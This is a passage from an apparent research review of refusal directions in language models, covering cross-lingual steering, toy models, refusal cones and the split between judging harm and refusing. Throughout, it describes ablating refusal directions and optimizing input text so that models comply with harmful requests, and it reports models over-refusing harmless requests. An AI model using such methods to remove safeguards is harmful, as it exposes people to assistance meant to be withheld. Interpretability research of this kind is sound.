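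A high AUROC is compatible with the low silhouette scores that Wang et al. and Ivanova report. The silhouette score uses distances across all dimensions, so two groups can be far apart along one direction and still score low because of variation in thousands of others.

Aziz and colleagues then used a small classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, to decide whether to add the direction to a request or ablate it. Refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still did not refuse, the classifier had mistaken 94% for harmless. Of those that Qwen still did not refuse, the classifier had correctly flagged 68%, and the method had added the direction without producing a refusal. Weak triggering of the direction therefore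 does not explain every failure in Qwen, although the researchers did not tune the strength of the addition for each language.

Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so tests should include both. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, added the English refusal direction to activations for requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. In Llama-3-8B, this raised refusal of harmful requests by about 80 percentage points in each language, but the model also refused at least 98% of harmless ones. Mistral-7B was more selective in Igala, where refusal of harmful requests rose by 75 points and the model refused 6% of harmless ones. Even this gain may be overstated, because a manual check found that most apparent refusals in the smaller models were statements that the model did not understand the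 language.

Faruna also reports that the method fails in Arabic, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings. The refusal rates differed even before steering. Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests in Faruna's test and about 84% in Wang and colleagues' test. Faruna's study is small and was done by one independent researcher, so the Arabic result needs replication.

Comparing directions without intervening on the model cannot show whether a direction is missing or present but not triggered. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) extracted harmful-minus-harmless directions from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in four models. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the cosine similarity between these directions and the English one was between −0.15 and 0.14 in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 0.46.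 They take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm. The results do show that the parallel directions Wang and colleagues found do not extend to every language. But Oppong and colleagues did not ablate or add any directions, and in Ivanova's experiment the English direction worked in Bashkir even though Bashkir's own direction was perpendicular to it.

In the lowest-resource languages, the model may not clearly represent that a request is harmful. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained a separate harmfulness probe for each of 18 languages. In languages such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, AUROC was at least 0.85 even where the models often complied, which again suggests that the requests did not trigger the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROC fell almost to chance in the later layers of all three models.

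This seems to conflict with Aziz and colleagues, who could still separate harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba. The choice of harmless requests may explain the difference. PolyRefuse takes them from Alpaca, so they differ from the harmful ones in topic and style as well as in harm. Ifebi and colleagues instead rewrote each harmful request into a harmless one with the same sentence structure and similar length. A direction that separates the PolyRefuse groups in Yoruba may therefore partly reflect topic or style.

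## Inducing a behaviour and suppressing it

In the language experiments, every request was harmful, so the reason for refusing stayed the same. Models also decline requests that exceed their abilities, leave out necessary information or conflict with a system prompt. Adding nearly any direction taken from these very different kinds of refusal makes a model refuse, which can make the direction look general. Ablating the same direction often leaves other refusals in place, which can make it look specific.

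### A toy model with two reasons to refuse

A toy model whose activations have two entries, (a, b), illustrates how this can happen. Here a measures how harmful a request is, b measures how far the request exceeds the model's abilities, and the model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 1. A harmful request gives (2, 0), an impossible one (0, 2) and an ordinary one (0, 0).

Subtracting the ordinary request's activation from the harmful one's gives the direction (1, 0). Subtracting it from the impossible request's activation gives (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, but adding 2 along either one raises the ordinary request's sum from 0 to 2 and the model refuses it, so an induction test gives the same result for both.

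Ablating the component along (1, 0) turns the harmful request into (0, 0), which the model answers. The impossible request has no component along (1, 0), so it stays at (0, 2) and the model still refuses it.

Now suppose a researcher extracts one direction from both kinds of refusal together. Their mean is (1, 1), so the direction is the diagonal, roughly (0.71, 0.71). Ablating it turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1). The coordinates of each now sum to 0, so the model answers both requests. Ablating the diagonal works on every input because the model's decision depends only on this sum, which the ablation always sets to 0.

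The same asymmetry appears in any model that refuses when a score w·h exceeds a threshold, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector, here (1, 1). Adding a·d to h changes the score by a(w·d), so if w·d is even slightly positive, a large enough a makes the model refuse any input. Ablating d lowers the score by (d·h)(w·d), which is limited because ablation removes only as much of d as h already contains.

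Real directions are rarely perpendicular. If the directions for two kinds of refusal have cosine similarity c and contribute equally to the score, ablating one direction reduces the score for the other kind of refusal by a fraction c. If that score starts at 2, ablation lowers it to 1.2 when c is 0.4, and the model still refuses, but to 0.8 when c is 0.6, and the model answers. Whether ablation transfers between moderately similar directions can therefore depend on how far above the threshold the score started.

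### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They collected 11 kinds of refusal from four datasets. Six concern safety or content policy: two general sets of harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Four have little to do with harm: requests that treat the model as a person, requests for abilities it lacks (such as transcribing audio), incomplete requests, and questions with no determinate answer. The eleventh comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to annihilate bed bugs.

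For each kind, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and XSTest) to 0.92 (hate speech and crimes). Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy (including XSTest) and one for the other four kinds.

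The method itself produces some of the similarity that a cosine of 0.5 suggests between two kinds of refusal, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign requests. If the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and benign requests were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions leading away from the benign corner would meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds shared nothing specific to refusal.

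Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own benign requests. They built 213 sets of four requests on the same topic and in a similar format: one that the model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge, one that it should refuse on safety grounds, and an answerable version of each. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across three chat models and three versions with extra refusal training. These are peak values, taken at the layer where each model's two directions aligned best, but they are still good evidence that refusals based on ignorance and on safety share a large component.

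The overlap was less symmetrical when Son and colleagues trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals distinguished unanswerable requests from answerable ones with 80–86% accuracy. Probes trained on refusals of unanswerable requests were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. A classifier trained on one kind of refusal can therefore work poorly on the other even when the two directions are closely aligned.

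### Adding a direction

To test induction, Joad and colleagues used 200 requests, half that the model should decline and half benign. In each half, they chose 50 that the unsteered model had refused and 50 that it had answered, so its accuracy before steering was 50%. They labelled the replies with the WildGuard classifier.

With strong steering, almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of the benign ones with every direction. Accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% across all directions and models. A model that refuses everything also scores 50% on this test, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much the behaviour changed.

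The direction from incomplete requests was the main exception. When the researchers added it to Llama, the model refused 65% of the requests it should decline and 70% of the benign ones. In Qwen the rates were 50% and 47%, almost the same as without steering.

At lower strengths, the directions were easier to distinguish. At one moderate strength, every direction made Gemma refuse more than 90% of the requests it should decline, but the four directions unrelated to safety made it refuse 38–40% of benign requests, while the other seven made it refuse 56–82%. The directions therefore become nearly interchangeable only at high strengths.

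At the weakest strength, Gemma's accuracy was between 82.5% and 87%, but some of the apparent gain over 50% probably did not come from steering. The model refused 20–29% of benign requests, and a push toward refusal is unlikely to have reduced that figure from 50%. Without steering, Llama refused 26% of benign requests rather than the intended 50%, so the starting rates may have been lower than the design assumed.

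Arditi and colleagues' direction may induce refusal because it represents harm rather than the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes adding two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, to a model's activations on harmless requests. Both could cause refusals, though the refusal direction generally caused more.

Steering can increase refusal without making a model refuse indiscriminately. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. Using questions that the image didn't contain enough information to answer, they subtracted each model's mean activation on those it attempted from its mean on those it refused. Adding this direction raised refusal by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points across the three models and seven versions of the instructions, but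 none of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image.

However, that last check is easy to pass. Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples of refusal. The fine-tuned models refused 88–95% of the unanswerable questions, but they too refused none of the 176 requests to describe an image. Describing an image is so different from answering a question without evidence that even a model with a very strong tendency to refuse can do it. Difficult but answerable questions about the same images would test over-refusal better.

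### Ablating a direction

To test suppression, Joad and colleagues pooled requests from all 11 kinds, using only requests that the models normally refused. They ablated one direction at a time and counted how many refusals disappeared. The table shows results for some of the directions derived from a single kind of request, followed by three results for directions derived from broader or more selective sets.

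| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| General harmful requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| All kinds mixed, main result | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| All kinds mixed, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
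| A selected set of general harmful requests | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

Joad and colleagues conclude from the main result that a direction derived from one kind of refusal transfers poorly to other kinds, while a direction derived from a mixture of all kinds captures a component they share. The toy model has the same pattern, with each axis suppressing one kind of refusal and the diagonal suppressing both.

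The appendix supports a weaker conclusion, because the main result doesn't come from a plain mixture of all 11 kinds. The 87.1% for Qwen matches the result for a direction from harmful requests in a single dataset, WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five mixtures of requests that the researchers had first filtered. Plain mixtures averaged only 35–46%, and Qwen's results across the five samples ranged from 17% to 64%.

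The choice of requests mattered at least as much as the number of kinds mixed together. The researchers derived two directions from WildGuardMix. The one from general harmful requests removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while the one from a selected set of those requests removed 75.8%. A direction from XSTest alone was also effective in Qwen, though the study reports its effect as 73.5% in one place and 91.8% in another. A direction from a single source can therefore suppress many kinds of refusal.

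The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of what a safety direction does. According to the text, ablating it nearly eliminates safety refusals. The detailed results support this: in Gemma, refusals fell from 100% to between 0% and 15% for the seven safety-related kinds, and to between 34% and 45% for the other four. But in the pooled test, the direction from general harmful requests removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, so the two sets of results are very unlikely to come from the same direction.

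The more effective safety direction removed over half of Gemma's refusals even for incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. So some refusals unrelated to harm depend on a direction found from harmful requests, though a substantial share do not. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the test requests based on what Gemma refuses.

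Some of the weak single-kind directions can't be used to test whether effects transfer, because they didn't suppress even their own kind of refusal. In Gemma, ablating the hate-speech direction removed about one of roughly 160 refusals across the seven safety-related kinds, which include hate speech.

The difference may come from how the researchers chose the directions. Arditi and colleagues tried candidates from many places in each model and kept one that suppressed refusal. Joad and colleagues chose one place per model and extracted the directions for all 11 kinds there. A different place might have yielded a working direction for hate speech, so the results don't show that none exists.

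### A shared core and differences in style

Directions that make a model refuse at similar rates can make it refuse in different ways. When asked how to steal from an old lady, a model steered with the direction derived from incomplete requests replies that it doesn't understand. The model replies that it is an AI and can't act in the real world when it is steered with the direction derived from requests that treat it as a person.

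Joad and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons given in 25 steered replies per direction. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it say its abilities were limited in every reply, even though it was answering requests it had originally refused. The direction from incomplete requests made it call the request unclear in 76% of replies. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was still the most common reason under the first direction, at 48%.

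Differences in topic could produce some of these effects, so the researchers rewrote the requests used to derive a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. After they rewrote safety requests as requests for abilities the model lacks, the new direction made Gemma cite its limited abilities in 26 of 50 replies, compared with 6 before steering. Four of the six rewrites shifted the reasons for refusal as intended, some by only a few replies. The directions therefore seem to reflect the reason for refusal as well as the topic.

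Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for what the directions have in common. An SAE is a separate neural network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few components from a large collection. Each component, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. The researchers ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on requests the model rightly refused than on benign ones it answered.

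For any two kinds of refusal in Gemma, the top 1,000 latents at a given layer overlapped by 73–98%. The researchers describe a core of latents shared by all kinds of refusal and a tail specific to one or a few, such as those associated with legal disclaimers or short expressions of confusion. Adding the directions of a few top-ranked latents raised refusal of harmful and benign requests, while random latents had much weaker effects. A shared core would explain why many directions can induce refusal, and the tail would explain why the replies differ.

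The size of this core is uncertain. The study reports almost 900 latents common to all 11 lists, but some pairs share fewer than 750, so the true number must be below 750. A list of 1,000 is also long for a network in which few latents are active at a time, so some of the shared entries may have little to do with refusal. The meanings of the latents are uncertain too. A language model labelled the same latent as public-harm communications based on examples from one dataset, and as unsupported types of media based on examples from another.

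Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found something closer to the toy model's separate axes. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. Gemma-2-9B refused both every time. Ablating latents associated with harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating latents associated with questions about the model lowered refusal of those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

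Both sets of latents could also induce refusal. Boosting one set made the model refuse 8 of 50 benign questions, and boosting the other made it refuse 7, whereas random latents caused none in 150 attempts. The model called learning Spanish potentially dangerous when the latents for harmful requests were boosted, and explained that a language model can't personally learn a language when the other set was.

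These results come from one model family, and the ablation tests used only 10 to 20 requests of each kind. The second ablation changed the wording of replies more than their content. According to a language model that judged the replies, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40%, but evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of replies after the ablation were neither.

### How many directions refusal needs

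Several directions together might suppress a kind of refusal that a single direction fails to suppress. Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared single refusal directions with larger sets. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that together reliably induce and suppress it.

They use two scores for a set of k directions. S_add(k) is the share of replies that show the behaviour after addition, and S_abl(k) is the share that no longer show it after ablation. A reply counts only if it is coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if it meets two conditions:

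- Up to t, adding directions never makes control worse: S_add(k + 1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k + 1) ≥ S_abl(k) for every k below t.
- Beyond t, more directions hardly help: S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t) for every k from t upward.

For example, if both scores were 40% with one direction, 70% with two and 95% with three or more, the dimensionality would be 3. The scores must also be high where they level off, which is why the definition includes the word "reliably". A set of directions that scored 5% at every size would meet both conditions at t = 1 without controlling anything.

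Wang and colleagues tested induction in their two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 50 harmless requests. They tested suppression on 50 examples in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

By this definition, safety refusal has a steering dimensionality of 1, since one direction was enough to induce and suppress it in the first two settings. The same directions had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse everything. In the toy model, if b now stands for the instruction, a harmful request with this instruction would be (2, 2). Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 2), and the model still refuses.

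The researchers then extracted directions for refusal on instruction, using pairs of refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Even five of these directions did not reliably control such refusals. In Llama, the gains from adding more directions levelled off at about three, but ablation was ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed some refusals but also made many replies incoherent, so a drop in refusals there does not show selective control.

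This doesn't show that refusal on instruction needs more than five directions, because Wang and colleagues extracted the two types of direction differently. The safety directions come from the end of the request, before the model replies. The directions for refusal on instruction come from the end of a complete question and reply, when the model has already refused or helped. They may therefore capture what a written refusal looks like rather than what leads the model to refuse. Comparing activations on the same requests with and without the instruction would make the two methods more similar.

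The small samples also limit precision. With 50 independent examples, an observed rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues generated three replies per request, which reduces the effect of random variation between replies but does not add new requests. Samples this small would still reveal a large failure, such as ablation that hardly works, but would make it difficult to tell whether scores level off at two directions or three.

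### What the tests can show about generality

When adding a direction makes a model refuse in a new context, the layers that produce refusals respond to that direction there, but the model's own refusals in that context may not use it. Joad and colleagues induced refusal with directions from 11 different sources and got much the same result at high strengths. Telling selective directions from ones that simply make the model refuse therefore requires measuring refusal rates for benign requests across a range of strengths.

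Suppressing refusals in a new context is stronger evidence of generality than inducing them, because it shows that refusals there depend on the component that ablation removed. This holds only if the replies are coherent and answer the request.

When a suppression test fails, the model may have another reason to refuse, or two reasons that are each sufficient, as in the (2, 2) example. Refusal may also reach the output by more than one route. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal goes through both the activations and the written reasoning in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

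The direction may also have been ineffective even on the kind of refusal it was extracted from. To rule this out, researchers can ablate the direction extracted from each kind of refusal and measure the effect on every kind separately, including its own. In the toy model, ablating each axis would suppress all refusals of its own kind and none of the other. Khindkar and Povarova ran this test on two kinds. Joad and colleagues report the effects of their 11 ablations only for the whole pool and two broad groups, so for most of the directions it is unclear how much of the weak effect is a failure to transfer.

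## Whether one working direction means one mechanism

When ablating a direction stops a model from refusing and adding it makes the model refuse, it is tempting to conclude that the model refuses by means of that direction. The argument has three premises:

1. Removing the direction d stops the behaviour.
2. Adding d produces the behaviour.
3. Neither intervention changes much else.

The conclusion is that the model computes the behaviour through d alone. For refusals of openly harmful requests in ordinary chat, the experiments of Arditi and colleagues largely support all three premises. But the conclusion is stronger than the premises, because it concerns what happens in the model when nobody intervenes. Joad and colleagues state that their interventions test whether a direction is relevant to refusal and do not establish causal mediation.

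### What each premise supports

The first premise is strong because the ablation acts throughout the model. If a later layer writes the component back, the next ablation removes it again. But the result doesn't show what the component was doing. It might carry the decision to refuse, the judgement behind that decision, or background information that later layers need for either. Refusal might also stop only because ablation can leave an unusual value that disrupts a later layer.

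Adding d partly addresses that worry. Random damage might stop a model from refusing, but it would rarely make the model decline a harmless request fluently and give a reason, as adding d does. This shows that later layers respond to d, but not that the model's own refusals use it.

The defence of the third premise is that general damage would lower scores on exams and mathematics problems, which ablation hardly changed in most models. However, scores on TruthfulQA did fall, which weakens this defence. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained new directions to control refusal with fewer side effects. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was on average 40% smaller with these directions than with the difference-in-means direction. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, the score fell from 70.8 to 67.9 with the new direction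 and to 63.3 with the difference-in-means direction. Some of what the difference-in-means direction removes is therefore unnecessary for controlling refusal.

Even if all three premises were exactly true, the conclusion could be false. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden units in which an intervention works through a unit that plays no part in normal behaviour. The first and third units, h₁ and h₃, copy the input x, and the second, h₂, is 0 for every input. Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always 0, the output normally depends on x only through h₃.

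Let x be 4 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let an output above 1 mean refusal. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves out h₃, the only unit that matters in normal use. Ablating v nevertheless turns the harmful request's activations from (4, 0, 4) into (2, −2, 4), and the output falls from 4 to 0. Adding 2.83 times v to the harmless request gives (2, 2, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 4. So v passes both tests, and the network has no other output to disturb, but its refusals never went through v. (The paper's own example copies the component along v from one run into another, which has a similar effect.)

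A difference-in-means direction would avoid this particular problem because h₂ is the same for both requests, so the direction's entry for h₂ would be 0. Directions trained to have an effect lack this protection. It is unclear how often real models behave like the tiny network. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that researchers disagree about whether one reported case involved a dormant pathway.

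### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the working direction is unique. They used gradient descent to adjust a vector in small steps toward a higher score. A vector scored high if ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then searched for regions of such directions, which they call concept cones.

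A concept cone is built from N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N. It contains every nonzero combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N in which no coefficient λ is negative. It counts as a refusal cone only if every direction in it controls refusal in the way just described. The definition excludes negative coefficients because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal.

To test each cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions became weaker as cones gained dimensions, especially in smaller models. One plausible reason is that larger models have longer activations (5,120 entries in Qwen 2.5 14B, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B version) and so more room for separate directions.

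Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that safety refusal has a steering dimensionality of 1, so a researcher needs only one direction to steer it. This is compatible with a cone of refusal directions, any one of which would be enough.

A model with a single rule for refusing can have such a cone. The toy model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 1, so it refuses a harmful request at (1, 1). Ablating any unit vector (p, q) with no negative entry lowers the sum from 2 to 2 − (p + q)². Because p² + q² = 1, (p + q)² lies between 1 and 2, so the new sum lies between 0 and 1 and the model answers. Adding 2 along the same vector to an ordinary request at (0, 0) raises the sum to at least 2, and the model refuses. Every direction in a quarter of the plane therefore passes both tests, although the model computes only one sum.

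The cone therefore shows that the direction is not unique, but it doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly argue that if many different steering vectors have the same effect on behaviour, we can't tell from that effect which of them represents the concept.

There is some evidence that the directions in a cone are not interchangeable. Wollschläger and colleagues drew a few directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each prompt. This prevented more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of replies with a single direction and keeping the best. The advantage disappeared with many attempts, but the advantage with few attempts suggests that different directions work on different prompts.

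### Independent directions

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers process the altered activation and may change that component. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

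They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, under which ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the other is present, relative to the length of the activation. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, and x′ the activation at the same layer when μ is ablated throughout. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if cos(x, λ) = cos(x′, λ) at every layer considered, and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. The researchers trained directions to come close to this condition at the last token of harmful prompts.

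The researchers found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each was less effective than the ones found before it, but clearly more effective than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together prevented more refusals, and ablating four or more outperformed ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

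Two directions can satisfy this condition and still feed the same decision. Suppose that a later layer computes c = a + b as a third entry of the activation, and the model refuses if c exceeds 1.5. The activation also has many other entries, so large that changes in a, b and c hardly affect its length. Ablating either a or b leaves the other unchanged and the length nearly constant, so the other direction's cosine with the activation hardly changes, and the two directions come very close to meeting the condition. Now take one harmful request with (a, b) = (2, 1) and another with (1, 2). Ablating a ends refusal of the first request only, ablating b ends refusal of the second only, and ablating both ends both refusals. The effects add up as they did in Gemma, but both directions act through c. The condition shows that the two inputs to the decision don't influence each other.

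The researchers trained all the directions toward the same target replies, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms can be.

Training a direction to have a large effect can also exaggerate what it does in normal use. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied interventions that copy part of an activation from one run into another. When the activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. Suppose that copying the whole raises a score by 4. One part might raise it by 6 while the rest lowers it by 2. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour the first part, although the network itself never produces an effect of 6 at that point.

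In one test on movie-review sentiment, directions trained in this way shifted the answers of six small models 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the natural effect, the excess largely disappeared across 14 models. They did not test refusal or ablation, so their results don't refute the cones or the independent directions. But Wollschläger and colleagues' training also rewards larger effects, so the strength of their directions may partly reflect the training.

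One of their tests bears on this worry. They checked whether input text alone, without an artificial intervention, could move the model's activations along the first independent direction. Text added to harmful prompts could greatly weaken the direction, and the model then complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated it. The 36% doesn't isolate the direction's contribution, though, because they had also optimized the added text to elicit compliance directly.

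### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A direction could control refusal by acting at any of several steps that lead to it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the judgement that a request is harmful from the decision to refuse it. In Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token that the chat format adds after the request.

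Ordinary prompts can't separate the two steps, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The researchers therefore used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, activations for the answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last closing token, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. The refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful requests at the second. Activations thus grouped mainly by harm at the first position and by refusal at the second, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

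Taking the difference in means at each place gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests induced refusal. In Llama-3, this happened in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

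Since both directions can cause refusal, the refusal rate alone can't show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and instructed the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The table shows the main tendencies in Qwen2, and the researchers report similar results for the other models.

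| Request | Intervention | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Remains "No" |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Remains "Certainly" |

Intervening on the harmfulness direction changed whether the model judged a request harmful, while intervening on the refusal direction generally did not. This supports the view that the refusal direction acts after the model has made that judgement. When a model refuses to discuss yoga and says the information could be harmful, it may therefore be giving a stock reason for a refusal that the intervention caused.

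The choice of answers weakens the test, because "No" is also a common way to start a refusal. Adding the refusal direction could make the model judge a request harmful but still answer "No", because the direction favours words of refusal. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce affirmative answers, which suggests that it affects the choice of words directly. A question with neutral answers, such as two letters whose meanings vary from trial to trial, would separate the verdict from the wording.

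Fine-tuning gives evidence that doesn't depend on this question. After Zhao and colleagues trained models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests too. But their activations at the end of those requests remained almost as close to the harmful group as before, so the models had largely stopped refusing without losing the information that the requests were harmful. Ifebi and colleagues found the same gap between encoding harmfulness and refusing in languages such as Turkish and Hindi.

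Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that judging a request harmful and refusing it can be separate in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and allow that the two may be interleaved in other models. In the models they studied, the refusal direction appears to cover only part of the process. Ablating it can change how the model responds to a harmful request without removing its judgement that the request is harmful.

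### Dormant features and written reasoning

Ablation can miss parts of a system that has backups. When one component fails, another that was previously inactive may take over, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for such backups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B by searching for sets of SAE latents whose joint removal ended a refusal.

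In both models, roughly two thirds of the latents in these sets were inactive on the prompts where the search had marked them as critical. Yet removing only the active ones worked on far fewer prompts. The researchers propose that suppressing the active latents allowed the inactive ones to activate and restore the refusal. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen active latents, which almost never ended a refusal.

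This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it first appears. Prakash and colleagues drew their candidates from the latents most closely aligned with the refusal direction, so the backups may also contribute to that direction. If so, ablating the whole direction would remove the original signal and the backups together, which would explain why it works so well.

In Llama, nearly three quarters of the dormant latents became active at formatting tokens, almost always the marker that opens every text. That marker comes before the request, and each token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens. These latents therefore can't have been detecting harm in the request, although later tokens may still use information from the marker. SAEs are also unstable. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data have only about 30% of their latents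 in common.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes part of the input for everything that follows. An early decision to refuse may therefore affect the answer through the text as well as through the activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied one such model, a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

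Shifting the activations away from refusal reversed about four in ten refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, about seven in ten when there was no written reasoning, and nearly all when the model wrote new reasoning during the shift. Giving the model this new reasoning without shifting the activations still reversed about half of the refusals. The new reasoning can therefore produce part of the effect by itself, but the largest effect required both the reasoning and the shift.

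The comparison lacks a condition that removes the reasoning without shifting the activations. Some of the increase from four in ten to seven in ten might come from the unusual format rather than from the loss of a channel that supports refusal. Yang and colleagues also did not test which sentences in the reasoning affected the answer, and they studied only one model.

If the shift acts before the reasoning begins, one direction can affect the outcome through two channels, the reasoning text and the later activations. The near-complete reversal when the model writes new reasoning, which a defender of the single direction can cite, is therefore also compatible with two channels.

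### A shared decision point or parallel routes

A single refusal direction is still plausible given the findings above. A model might detect danger, missing information and forbidden topics in different ways, then combine the results in one step that decides whether to refuse. Many directions would then influence refusal because they all lead to that step. The refusal direction would control the decision but would not explain how the model reached it.

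Zhao and colleagues found the pattern this account predicts within safety refusals. Their harmfulness directions differed noticeably across risk categories, but their refusal directions were very similar. Two other results also fit this account. Joad and colleagues found a core of SAE latents in all their kinds of refusal, and Son and colleagues found that adding either their knowledge-based or their safety-based direction generally increased refusal.

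In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) provide the most direct support. They compared three ways to find a refusal vector: difference-in-means, training the vector to make example replies more likely, and training it to favour one of two contrasting replies. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. They then traced how each vector affected the output by finding its circuit, a subset of the connections between the model's components that accounts for most of the effect.

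They measured the quality of a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (effect through the circuit − effect with no connections) / (effect through the whole model − effect with no connections)

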